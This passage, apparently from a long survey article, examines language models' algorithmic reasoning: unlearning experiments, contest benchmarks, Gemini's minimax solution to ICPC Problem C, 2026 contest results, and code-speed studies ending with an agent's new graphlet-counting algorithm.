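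The results for Knuth–Morris–Pratt suggest the opposite problem, that the training removed too much. The original model solved this task in every trial, but after the training it succeeded in only 18 per cent, even when given a complete description of the algorithm. A programmer who had forgotten the algorithm could still follow written instructions. The model seems to have lost some ability to work with the idea, or learned to avoid it. In either case, its failure to reinvent the algorithm unaided is weak evidence that the algorithm is too hard to invent.

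The training may also have removed too little. Prim's algorithm is very similar to Dijkstra's. It also adds the nearest remaining node at each step, but it measures distance from the network built so far, not from the start. In the failed Dijkstra trial, the model's output raised the central idea of processing nodes in order of their current distance, then rejected it as Prim's technique. A model that can still produce Prim's algorithm is one small change away from Dijkstra's, so a success here looks more like adaptation than derivation. The reverse case makes the results even harder to interpret. With Prim's algorithm removed and Dijkstra's intact, the model failed in all 128 trials, and in another 128 with a general hint. Because the algorithms are so similar, the difficulty of the discovery can hardly explain this asymmetry, which probably reflects how the training happened to affect each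 one.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't certify that the knowledge was completely removed. The 99.8 per cent figure measures whether the model discloses knowledge when someone asks about the algorithm, and a model trained to withhold it would also score well. They also copied the treated model's behaviour into a partly scrambled version of itself, which is meant to destroy leftover knowledge, and the resulting model could recover the same algorithms without hints. This makes the successes more credible. Still, they changed their description of the aim from erasing knowledge in the first version to suppressing direct recall in the revised one, which is a weaker but more accurate claim.

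The revision adds a gentler intervention that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Zhao and colleagues collected the tokens with which the model began the names of algorithms, including misspellings such as "Djikstra", and blocked them. They blocked 42 tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. That model's average success rate over the twenty algorithms, without hints, fell from 80.7 to 57.9 per cent. Among larger models, Qwen3.8-27B fell from 93.8 to 75.9 per cent and Google's Gemma 4 31B from 98.6 to 77.8 per cent. Blocking the names also lowered scores on general tests by a few points, so part of the fall may come from the missing tokens themselves.

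The effect varied greatly between algorithms. With the names blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still wrote Dijkstra's algorithm in 93 per cent of trials, describing it as picking the node with the smallest current distance, so it evidently could recall the procedure without the name. For the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the connections of smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, its success rate fell from 69.5 per cent to zero. In one trial, it fell back on an obvious but wrong program that found the smallest total weight needed to cut off a single node. If two triangles are joined by one connection and every connection has weight 1, cutting off a single node removes a weight of at least 2, while cutting the joining connection removes a weight of 1.

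## Finding the key observation in contest problems

In the forgetting experiments, the model had to recover the algorithm. Contestants seldom have to do that because they know the standard algorithms, and much of the difficulty lies in noticing the property of a problem that lets one of them apply. HumanEval problem 109, on sorting a list by rotation, needs no technique once a programmer sees the list as a circle. Contest problems vary in how much they require each skill, so a total score doesn't show which one a model lacks.

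### How medalists sorted the problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* tried to separate the skills by hand. It collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC (a contest for university teams) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, or IOI (its counterpart for school students), taking each one while its contest was running, before solutions appeared online. Medalists from international contests on its team then labelled the problems as knowledge-heavy, logic-heavy or observation-heavy.

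A knowledge-heavy problem is easy for anyone who knows the right technique. In one example, S and T are strings of zeros and ones, up to a million digits long, and the task is to find the fewest digits to flip in T so that it occurs somewhere in S. Comparing T with S at every position takes O(nm) time, where n and m are the lengths of S and T. Two digits s and t differ exactly when s(1 − t) + (1 − s)t equals 1, so the number of mismatches at a position is a sum of products. The fast Fourier transform, a standard tool, computes these sums for all positions at once in O((n + m) log(n + m)) time. Few people could invent it during a contest, but many contestants bring prewritten code for it.

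Logic-heavy problems need a careful derivation. One asks how many ways up to 200 numbers can be divided into groups whose imbalances add up to at most t, where a group's imbalance is its largest number minus its smallest. A dynamic program can go through the numbers in increasing order and track how many groups are still open. If it subtracts the smallest number when a group opens and adds the largest when it closes, the running total can be as large as the sum of all the numbers, and the program takes up to about 4 × 10⁹ steps. But a group's imbalance is also the sum of the gaps between neighbouring numbers from its smallest to its largest, so the group 2, 5, 9 has imbalance 3 + 4 = 7. If the program instead adds each gap once for every open group, the total never falls, so it can discard any total above t. With t at most 1,000, this takes about 4 × 10⁷ steps.

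**An observation-heavy problem** can be solved with a short program once you find one key insight. In the medalists' example, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same, but at least one of his must be blue. A player who can't move loses. The player with more cells of their own colour wins. If the numbers are equal, the player who takes the last neighbouring red-blue pair wins, so only the stretches of alternating colours matter. Each move removes two neighbouring cells from such a stretch. In a single stretch of four cells, the first player wins by removing the middle two. In a stretch of five, every first move leaves exactly one more move, so the first player loses.

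Game theory has a standard way to assign a value to each stretch length and to combine the values of several stretches. Computing the values up to length n takes O(n²) time, which is far too slow for n = 500,000. But a contestant who prints the first few hundred values can see that they repeat every 34 from length 100 onwards. A small table then covers every length, and the program fits in about twenty lines.

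### The weaknesses of 2025

The medalists' team also sorted the problems by difficulty, using the ratings that Codeforces gives to both people and problems. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem that shares their rating. Problems rated up to 2000 counted as easy, those up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard. More than 99.9 per cent of participants failed to solve the hard problems, and so did all 20 models. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting, solved 83.1 per cent of the easy problems and 53.5 per cent of the medium ones with a single program for each.

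Human contestants performed about equally well across problem types, while the models' performance varied. On segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming, o4-mini performed above the Codeforces grandmaster threshold. On game theory, greedy algorithms and problems without a standard type, most models' ratings fell below 1500. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models tended to keep using the familiar algorithm when a contest problem was altered.

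To see how the models went wrong, the medalists compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in the implementation. They also failed 45 more times on the sample inputs in the problem statement. People normally catch such failures by running the program, which o3-mini could not do in this test, so some of the gap between models and people came from the test conditions.

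Extra attempts helped a lot. At a medium reasoning setting, o4-mini's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, though it still solved no hard problems. Game theory, greedy algorithms and problems with many separate cases were among the five categories that gained most. The medalists say this is because a solver can often guess the conclusion in such problems without proving it. Longer reasoning helped much less in these categories. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was rated nearly 1,400 points above DeepSeek-V3 on combinatorics, but its gain on game theory was almost its smallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at game theory with reasoning switched on.

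*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human contestants on 403 problems from 72 school olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025, using the official results. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the best one counted. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored 82 per cent of the contestants on average and won a gold medal, which requires a place in the top tenth, in half of the contests.

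Zou and colleagues seem to contradict the medalists, who had counted dynamic programming and trees among the models' strengths. GPT-5 solved 76 per cent of the sorting problems but only 47 per cent of those on dynamic programming and 38 per cent of those on trees. Zou and colleagues attribute this gap to the creative observations and intricate states that the harder categories require.

The two measures probably explain the disagreement. Zou and colleagues report the share of problems solved, while the medalists' ratings account for difficulty. In the medalists' collection, dynamic programming problems have an average rating of 2431, compared with 1578 for ad hoc problems, which have no standard type. If olympiads are similar, a low pass rate on dynamic programming may only mean that those problems are harder for everyone. GPT-5's 43 per cent on ad hoc problems is then more informative, because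 these should have been among the easiest. Judging from the percentages, that figure is based on only 23 problems.

Fewer of the stronger models' programs exceeded the time limit, although crashes remained common. But every model did worse on the later parts of a problem, which usually remove restrictions on the input and so require a more general or faster algorithm.

Zou and colleagues found little sign of memorization. The models did no worse on problems that appeared after their training data ended, and GPT-5's accepted programs were very different from the official ones, with a median similarity of 0.11 on a plagiarism detector's scale from 0 to 1. But the detector compares code, and two very different programs can use the same idea.

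### Problem C of the 2025 ICPC World Finals

In September 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think found an observation that all 139 university teams in a major programming contest had missed. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model solved Problem C within half an hour. None of the teams solved it in five hours.

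In the problem, a liquid enters at the highest station of a network and runs downhill through ducts into reservoirs. A duct delivers fixed percentages of its flow to stations or reservoirs lower down. The task is to set the ducts so that all the reservoirs are full as soon as possible. The statement, reprinted in *All ICPC entries*, allows up to 10,000 stations, 20,000 ducts and three reservoirs. Since a duct can be open, closed or partly open, there are infinitely many configurations. If the reservoirs are the same size, the one with the smallest inflow fills last, so the aim is to make the smallest inflow as large as possible.

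Dynamic programming does not work directly, because no single number measures how good a station is. Sending liquid to a station that mostly feeds reservoir A is useful only if enough reaches B by other routes. Gemini's solution avoids this problem by giving every reservoir a priority. We can take the priorities to be non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and score a configuration by the sum of its inflows, weighted by priority.

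Once the priorities are fixed, each station has a value, which is the best score possible from one unit of liquid there. A reservoir's value is its priority. A duct's value is the average of the values at its outlets, weighted by the percentages. A station's value is that of its best duct, because splitting the flow between two ducts gives an average of their values, which can't exceed the larger one. The stations are numbered from highest to lowest in the problem statement, so a program that starts at the lowest has all the values it needs when it reaches each station, and it finds the best possible score in a single pass over the ducts.

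That score is at least as large as the answer to the original problem, because a weighted average of the inflows can't be smaller than the smallest inflow. Every choice of priorities therefore gives an upper bound, and Gemini's solution searches for the priorities that give the lowest one, those that make the flow "most constrained" in Lin and Cheng's words.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that the lowest bound is the exact answer. If x stands for a configuration, fⱼ(x) for the inflow to reservoir j and wⱼ for its priority, then

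max over x of min over j of fⱼ(x) = min over w of max over x of Σ wⱼ fⱼ(x)

The theorem requires that any mixture of two possible results is also possible, and partly open ducts ensure this. If half of the liquid followed one configuration and half followed another, the flow in each duct would be the average of the two, and some setting of the ducts produces that flow. Partly open ducts therefore make the restatement valid, though they also make the configurations impossible to list.

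As a small example of the equality, suppose there is one station and two reservoirs, A and B. Duct P delivers 90 per cent of its flow to A and 10 per cent to B, and duct Q delivers 30 per cent to A and 70 per cent to B.

| Priority of A | Priority of B | Value of duct P | Value of duct Q | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
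| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The lowest bound is 0.50, and sending a third of the liquid through P and two thirds through Q achieves it by giving each reservoir exactly half. If all the liquid had to go through one duct, the smallest inflow could be at most 0.30, using Q, and the restated problem would give the wrong answer.

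The last column falls and then rises, as it does in general. Each configuration's score changes along a straight line as the priorities change. The best score at each point is the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always bowl-shaped. A ternary search finds the bottom. It computes the best score at one third and two thirds of the range and discards the outer third next to the higher value, because the bottom can't lie there. Forty rounds shrink the range by a factor of about ten million.

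With three reservoirs, the program has to choose only two priorities, because the three sum to 1. An outer search tries values of the first, and for each one an inner search finds the best second. The results of the inner searches again form a bowl. With forty rounds of two trials at both levels, this makes 80 × 80 = 6,400 passes over at most 20,000 ducts. A fast compiled program can do these roughly 1.3 × 10⁸ duct evaluations in seconds.

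All the parts are standard, so this is adaptation by the distinction made earlier. It was difficult adaptation, though, because the problem is about pipes, with no mention of priorities or games, and the teams that missed the connection were among the best in the world. It is less clear how the system reached the idea. Lin and Cheng explain that several copies of Gemini each proposed solutions, ran them on tests and improved them based on all the attempts, so the observation may have been one of many ideas, most of which failed.

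Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the same contest.

### How much does the wording matter?

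If the hard part of Problem C was restating it, models might solve many more problems when given a restated version. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. A language model rewrote each problem without seeing the answer. One kind of rewrite listed the intermediate goals, another recast the task, for instance as a planning problem, and a third removed the story. Checks by rules, by a second model and by people were meant to ensure that the correct answer stayed the same.

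Eight models then tried the original and rewritten versions. On the original wording, they solved between 42.5 and 63.6 per cent of the problems. When Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model solved any version of it, the range rose to between 80.0 and 86.4 per cent. The models could evidently carry out the solutions to many problems they had missed in the original wording, so part of the difficulty lay in the formulation.

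Choosing the best version afterwards overstates the models' ability, because the choice uses the correct answer. Each problem had at least six versions, including the original. A model that guessed at random on a yes-or-no question would get at least one of six right 98 per cent of the time. Some of the logic problems have only a few possible answers, so any rewording that changes a model's answer can produce the right one.

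Zhang and colleagues ran controls on one model, GPT-4o mini, to measure this effect.

| What GPT-4o mini received | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one attempt | 43.7% |
| Original wording, six attempts | 54.8% |
| Original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original and a fixed set of the structured rewrites | 76.0% |

Paraphrasing alone accounts for about half of the gain, so the structured rewrites have a real but smaller advantage. Part of that advantage may come from variety. The structured rewrites often turned correct answers into wrong ones, and more varied versions are more likely to include one that succeeds by chance.

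The fairest test uses a rule fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues used the first set of problems to work out which rewrite suited each type, then applied that rule to 1,064 new problems. Average accuracy rose from 61.7 to 63.8 per cent, but hardly changed on programming problems. When a model chose the rewrites without the rule, accuracy fell to 60.0 per cent. Some rewrite would often have helped, but picking the right one in advance is hard, and contestants need the same skill.

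The study is only indirect evidence about algorithms. Its programming problems come from HumanEval and a similar collection of short exercises, and its tests check whether the output is correct, with no requirement on growth rates. In one successful rewrite, the task was to add a tuple to a list. The model had first changed the list in place, and after the rewrite it returned a new list, as the tests required. That rewrite cleared up an ambiguous request, whereas the priority values in Problem C change the problem the program has to solve.

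### Contest results in 2026

Two of the main findings of 2025 no longer hold for the strongest systems. The first is that models can't solve the hardest problems. In July 2026, an OpenAI system competed in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, one of the most prestigious programming competitions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division.

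Przemysław Dębiak, a leading competitor known as Psyho, described problems in this division as requiring a lot of thought but relatively little programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That is close to the medalists' definition of observation-heavy. The system earned 8,300 points and the best human 4,300. Given the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the best human must have solved A, B and D, since no human solved C or E.

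The system made several failed attempts at D and E, and took about three hours to solve D. Its makers had given it a large amount of computing power, and AtCoder judges submissions during the contest, so the system could learn from failed submissions. Dębiak's impression was that earlier systems solved a problem quickly or not at all, while this one could keep making progress.

The IOI of August 2026 overturned the second finding, that the best contestants were still ahead. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 of 600 points (People's Daily, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). A system from the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4 on the same problems, which it attempted during the contest, before they became public (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). It kept to the contestants' time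 limits, had no internet access and made at most 50 submissions per problem. The run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it.

Nvidia's system searches much more widely than a person can. In each of the first four rounds, its model writes 200 programs for a problem. The system groups similar programs, submits ten dissimilar ones, and shows the model which parts of the problem each one solved. In the last round, the model writes 1,000 programs, and the system runs them on its own test inputs to pick the final ten. During the contest it used up to 760 graphics processors.

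The IOI gives partial credit for slower algorithms that handle only the smaller inputs, so the scores in each round also reflect how quickly a program's running time grows with input size. On the 2025 problems, a single program from an earlier version of the model earned 50.7 per cent of the points on average, and five rounds of the search raised this to 84 per cent. In five later runs on the 2026 problems with a simpler version of the search, the system averaged 521.72 points, and its lowest score, 495.0, was just below Xu's.

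Models have also become better at solving problems in a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues tested several openly available models on LiveCodeBench Pro, and GLM-5.2 solved 83.8 per cent of the problems with one program each. That is slightly higher than the best 2025 model's score on the easy problems alone. The result is less reliable than the contest results because the problems were public before 2026, so GLM-5.2 may have trained on them. It also covers the whole benchmark, so it does not show whether models still struggle more with problems that depend on an observation than with those that depend on knowledge.

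Someone who asks an ordinary model once should expect less. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three IOI tasks at a medium reasoning setting, with one attempt and no chance to test its program. The model's average result over nine wordings of the request was better than the human contestants' on only one of the three tasks. The contestants had five hours and up to fifty submissions per task.

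## Beating the fastest human program

A programming contest only requires programs to be fast enough, so a system can win without writing the fastest program for any of the problems. A stricter test compares the model's program with the fastest human-written one, which may be a contestant's submission or a library that specialists have tuned for years. A model that wins may have lowered the growth rate of the running time or only the constant factor, and a single speedup figure doesn't show which.

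### The gap in 2025

In 2025, models usually lost to human programs. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models with human solutions to 623 contest problems in six programming languages. A model's score on a problem is the human program's running time divided by the model's, capped at 100 per cent, or 0 if the model's program fails any test. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had the highest average score, 62 per cent.

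That figure reflects correctness as well as speed, because Qwen3 32B solved only 70 per cent of the problems. As with ENAMEL, dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average for correct programs alone.

| Model | Efficiency score | Correct programs | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 62.2% | 70.4% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3% | 72.8% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 56.2% | 0.85 |
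| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 79.4% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 43.6% | 0.56 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems but wrote rather slow programs, perhaps partly because of how it implemented its algorithms. It solved 79.94 per cent of problems in both Python and Go, but its correct programs averaged 0.83 in Python and 0.39 in Go. A model that can produce a fast algorithm in one language can presumably produce it in the other, so much of the gap in Go probably comes from the implementation. This is an inference, since Qing and colleagues measured the gap but did not analyse its causes.

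EffiBench-X also couldn't show a model beating people, because under the cap a program a thousand times faster than the human one scores the same as a tie. The human programs were accepted contest submissions and published solutions, not necessarily the fastest that exist. Where a language had no human program, OpenAI's o3-mini translated one from another language.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the cap to 5 in *Controlled Self-Evolution for Algorithmic Code Optimization* and counted only problems the model had already solved with a direct request. On the Python and C++ versions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 64 per cent and GPT-5 averaged 60 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 62 per cent, because they leave out failures. The newer models' correct programs were still slower than the human ones on average, even though one much faster program could now offset several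 slower ones. A search that drafted several strategies and then tried 30 revised programs per problem raised the averages to 73 and 68 per cent.

AlgoTune, another benchmark from 2025, uses a harder baseline, the programs in widely used numerical libraries such as SciPy and scikit-learn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 154 tasks contributed by experts, among them file compression, encryption and convex optimization. The model works in a loop with a fixed budget per task. It edits its program, runs it, measures where the time goes, and checks the output against tests it can't see. The harness keeps the fastest correct version and divides the library's running time by that version's to get a speedup. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speedups s₁ to s₁₅₄,

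score = 154 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₅₄)

so a score of 1 means no improvement. The harmonic mean rewards steady gains and almost ignores spectacular ones. A model that doubled the speed of every task would score 2. A model that made a single task a million times faster and left the other 153 unchanged would score 1.007. An asymptotic discovery on one task would therefore be nearly invisible in the score, and anyone looking for discoveries has to read the programs.

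*Is Manual Software Optimization a Thing of the Past?* (Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar, September 2026) reports modest speedups over mature numerical libraries but no algorithmic improvements. Similarly, in *Evaluating Efficiency and Novelty of LLM-Generated Code for Graph Analysis* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 beat human-written programs at counting the triangles in a network by optimizing established algorithms.

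### Training a model on running time

Models may write slow programs because nobody trained them to write fast ones. Reinforcement learning for programming usually rewards a model when its program passes the tests, however long the program takes to run. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues made running time part of the reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (July 2026).

Simply adding running time to the reward did little. The original tests took 0.09 seconds on average, so random variation in the timings could hide the difference between a fast program and a slow one. When only speed was rewarded, the share of correct programs fell to zero. The researchers therefore generated tests with larger inputs, ran them on separate machines, and ranked each program against human solutions to the same problem. In the version that worked best, a program earned the reward only if it was correct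 and ranked in the fastest 30 per cent.

They tested the models on 302 problems held out from this training. The strongest of the three was Meta's CWM 32B.

| Share of CWM 32B's programs | Usual training | Training on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Correct and among the fastest half of human solutions | 30.7% | 50.4% |
| Correct and among the fastest 30 per cent | 13.7% | 30.9% |
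| Correct and among the fastest 10 per cent | 3.3% | 9.8% |

After the usual training, the correct programs were slightly slower than typical human submissions, with 44 per cent ranking in the faster half of the human solutions. After training on speed, that share rose to 72 per cent.

To find out where the gains came from, Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest of 20 programs from each version of the model with the fastest human solution in their dataset. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, compared each pair of programs with their authorship hidden and judged which was faster, why, and whether the faster one had a lower growth rate. The version trained on speed beat the usual one on 200 of the 224 problems that had a clear winner, but mostly through implementation. In 47 per cent of the pairs that the judge could classify, the trained model won by reading input or writing output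 faster. It won another 34 per cent through constant-factor changes, such as leaving a loop early, and fewer through a lower growth rate.

| Faster program | Slower program | Share of classified pairs won with a lower growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on speed | Model with usual training | 13% |
| Fastest human solution | Model with usual training | 22% |
| Fastest human solution | Model trained on speed | 16% |
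| Model trained on speed | Fastest human solution | 7% |

People won 67 per cent of the direct contests with the trained model. They won with a lower growth rate about twice as often as the model did.

The last two rows are less reliable than the first. When comparing a human's program with the trained model's, the judge picked the faster one only 59 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only pairs that the judge got right in at least three of ten tries, but random guessing would pass that filter 95 per cent of the time. When they checked the judge's labels by hand, 94.8 per cent of those on growth rates were right, but they checked only pairs in which both programs came from a model. The judge also failed to classify 22 per cent of those pairs. Chambon and colleagues suspect that algorithmic improvements are more common among the unclassified pairs, since they are harder to spot than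 faster input handling.

Some of the growth-rate gains are large. In one AtCoder problem, two players take turns drawing one or more cards from the top of a deck of up to 2,000 visible cards, and each keeps only the last card drawn. The first player tries to maximize the difference between the two final cards, and the second tries to minimize it. The usual model's program tries every possible draw from every position, which takes O(N²) steps for N cards. The trained model's program considers only two moves for the first player, taking the whole deck or leaving one card, which the opponent must take. Leaving more cards can't help, because the opponent can then leave one card, which produces the same final pair as the second option. The measured time fell from 55.1 to 9.2 seconds. This was the problem's intended solution, so the model only matched what people had already found.

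### Codeforces 571A: a formula in place of a loop

The study's clearest asymptotic win over a human program is on Codeforces problem 571A, "Lengthening Sticks". The input is three stick lengths a, b and c and a budget ℓ, each at most 300,000. The task is to count the ways to lengthen the sticks by whole units, using at most ℓ in total, so that they form a proper triangle.

Both programs start from the total number of ways to use the budget, (ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2)(ℓ + 3)/6, and subtract the failures, in which one stick is at least as long as the other two together. Only one stick can be that long at a time, so a program can count the failures for each stick separately and add them up.

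Let x, y and z be the units added to a, b and c. Stick a is too long if a + x ≥ b + y + c + z. The human program loops over x. For each x, the sum y + z can be at most k, the smaller of a − b − c + x and ℓ − x, and there are (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 ways to choose y and z within that limit. The loop can run from x = 0 to the full budget ℓ, so each stick takes O(ℓ) steps.

The model's program is equivalent to a sum over s = y + z, which has fewer cases to add up. There are s + 1 ways to divide s units between b and c. Suppose that d = b + c − a is positive. Then x must be at least d + s for stick a to be too long, and at most ℓ − s to stay within the budget, which leaves ℓ − d + 1 − 2s possible values. If ℓ is at least d, the number of failures is therefore

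Σ (s + 1)(C − 2s), for s from 0 to m

where C = ℓ − d + 1 and m is (ℓ − d)/2 rounded down. Both parts of this sum have standard formulas, so the total is

C(m + 1)(m + 2)/2 − 2m(m + 1)(m + 2)/3

A program can evaluate this formula with the same few operations for any ℓ, so each stick takes O(1) time if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. A similar formula covers a stick that is too long from the start.

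For three sticks of length 1 and a budget of 3, d = 1, C = 3 and m = 1. The formula gives 9 − 4 = 5 failures for each stick. The human loop also gives 5: one at x = 1, three at x = 2 and one at x = 3. Subtracting 3 × 5 from the total of 20 leaves 5 valid ways. One leaves the sticks unchanged, three lengthen two sticks by one unit each, and one lengthens all three by one unit.

The growth rate fell from O(ℓ) to O(1) per stick, but the measured time fell only from 17.2 to 13.5 seconds, a factor of 1.28. Chambon and colleagues attribute the small gain to the limit on ℓ. The formula takes only a few dozen operations, so most of the 13.5 seconds is presumably the fixed cost of starting Python and reading the input for every test. The winning program for another problem in the paper supports this explanation, since it runs a loop of at most 100 steps and still took 12.7 seconds. The human loops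 in 571A would then account for only about 3.7 of the 17.2 seconds. If the inputs were 100 times as large, the loops would take about 370 seconds and the formula almost no extra time, so the speedup would be about 28.

People could write a faster program than the human one. In the study, "best human" means the fastest correct solution in the dataset, which may not be the fastest ever submitted to Codeforces. The programmer had no reason to replace the loop, since it takes fewer than a million steps and finishes well within the time limit. Summing a polynomial with a formula is textbook algebra, so the model's advantage was that it kept improving a program that was already fast enough.

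The paper's other two wins over human programs are smaller still. In one, both programs run in linear time, and the time fell from 17.7 to 17.4 seconds. In the other, the growth rate fell from O(td) to O(t), but t is at most 100 and d at most 10, and the time fell by 3 per cent. The judge labelled all three wins "algorithmic", so the label alone doesn't indicate a lower growth rate.

### Two scientific programs

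People rarely give contest solutions much attention after they pass, but may work on scientific software for years. Models have often done badly at speeding up such software. Chambon and colleagues report that on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark built from real speed improvements to Python libraries, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct changes 81 per cent of the time but achieved only 4.1 per cent of the experts' speedup. As of September 2026, agents still reached less than a quarter of the expert speedup on such benchmarks, according to Poličar and colleagues.

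Their own study examines three programming tasks in depth. They gave each one to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People set the goal, the criteria for correctness and a way to check them, then left the agent to work alone, in some cases for several hours. With only three tasks, all chosen by specialists, the study can't show how often an agent would succeed, but it does show what one can do with a precise goal and a reliable check.

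The first program was openTSNE, which draws maps of large datasets, such as measurements of individual cells, so that similar items lie close together. Exact t-SNE takes O(N²) time for N items, so openTSNE offers two approximations: Barnes–Hut, which takes O(N log N), and FIt-SNE, which takes O(N). The agent had to speed up the main phase of the calculation without changing either approximation or its accuracy. It ran the project's 174 unit tests after every change and kept only changes that saved time.

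Overnight, it tried about 60 ideas and kept 34.

| Method, 500,000 items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes–Hut, one thread | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| FIt-SNE, one thread | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Barnes–Hut, eight threads | 12 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| FIt-SNE, eight threads | 140 seconds | 28 seconds |

All of these are constant-factor speedups, between 4.4 and 7.7. Most came from better use of memory, more parallel work and specialized versions of the code. The agent also found a mathematical simplification that cut the time of one FIt-SNE stage by about a quarter without changing the growth rate. FIt-SNE's growth rate could not be lower, because the program must output a position for each of the N items. The phase the agent worked on usually takes 80 to 90 per cent of the total running time, so a complete run would be about 2.6 to 4.6 times as fast.

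The second task did involve a lower growth rate, though the idea behind it was already known. Single-sample gene set enrichment analysis, or ssGSEA, scores how strongly a set of related genes stands out in one biological sample. It ranks all the genes from most to least active and goes down the list, tracking the fraction of the set's genes and the fraction of all other genes seen so far. The score is the sum of the differences between the two fractions at every position, so a set concentrated near the top scores high. GSEApy, the fastest existing implementation, goes through the whole list for each combination of sample and gene set.

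A shortcut makes this unnecessary. In a list of N genes, a gene at position r contributes to the running fraction at every position from r to N, which is N − r + 1 times. Suppose there are five genes and the group's two are at positions 1 and 3. They contribute 5 and 3 times, so the first fraction sums to (5 + 3)/2 = 4. All five genes together contribute 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 times, which leaves 7 for the other three, so the second fraction sums to 7/3. The score is 4 − 7/3, or about 1.67. This calculation needs only the positions of the group's genes. The real method also weights genes by rank, which adds a factor to some terms. With 20,000 genes and a group of 100, each score takes about 100 terms instead of 20,000 steps.

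The GSVA package already had a formula of this kind, but its implementation didn't achieve the gain. The agent built on that formula and rewrote the whole calculation as a matrix multiplication. One matrix records which genes belong to which group, and the other holds values based on each gene's rank in each sample, so a single product gives the sums for every combination of group and sample. The program skips the zeros that make up most of the first matrix. The scores had to match those of the existing libraries exactly.

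For 2,000 gene sets and 1,000 samples, the time fell from 5 minutes with GSEApy to 2.2 seconds, which is 136 times faster. The agent had made a known asymptotic improvement work in practice. The gap also widened as the number of gene sets grew, but this isn't separate evidence of a lower growth rate. A program that ranks the genes once per sample and then scores each set very quickly would show the same pattern, because the ranking time matters less as the number of sets grows.

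### A new way to count graphlets

The third task comes closest to a discovery. Graphlets are small connected patterns within a network, such as a triangle or a path of three nodes, and researchers use them to describe a node's surroundings. A node's role depends on its position in the pattern, so the middle node in a path of three has a different role from the two ends. These roles are called orbits, and the task is to count how often each node occupies each orbit in patterns of up to five nodes.

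Listing all the patterns takes O(nd⁴) time, where n is the number of nodes and d is the largest number of connections that any node has. Orca, a widely used program that Tomaž Hočevar and Janez Demšar published in 2014, avoids most of this work by deriving the counts for larger patterns from those for smaller ones. For example, a node with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours. Each pair is either connected, which makes a triangle with the node, or unconnected, which puts the node in the middle of a path. If exactly one pair makes a triangle, the other five must make paths, so the program doesn't have to look for them. Relations like this reduce the expected time to O(nd³).

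Poličar and colleagues asked the agent for a program that scales better than Orca. After several hours, the agent produced what they call an entirely new algorithm, which was faster than Orca on every network they tested. On a network of human protein interactions with about 22,000 nodes and 340,000 connections, it took 13 seconds, about 160 times faster than Orca's 35 minutes. They estimate that listing all the patterns would have taken three and a half days.

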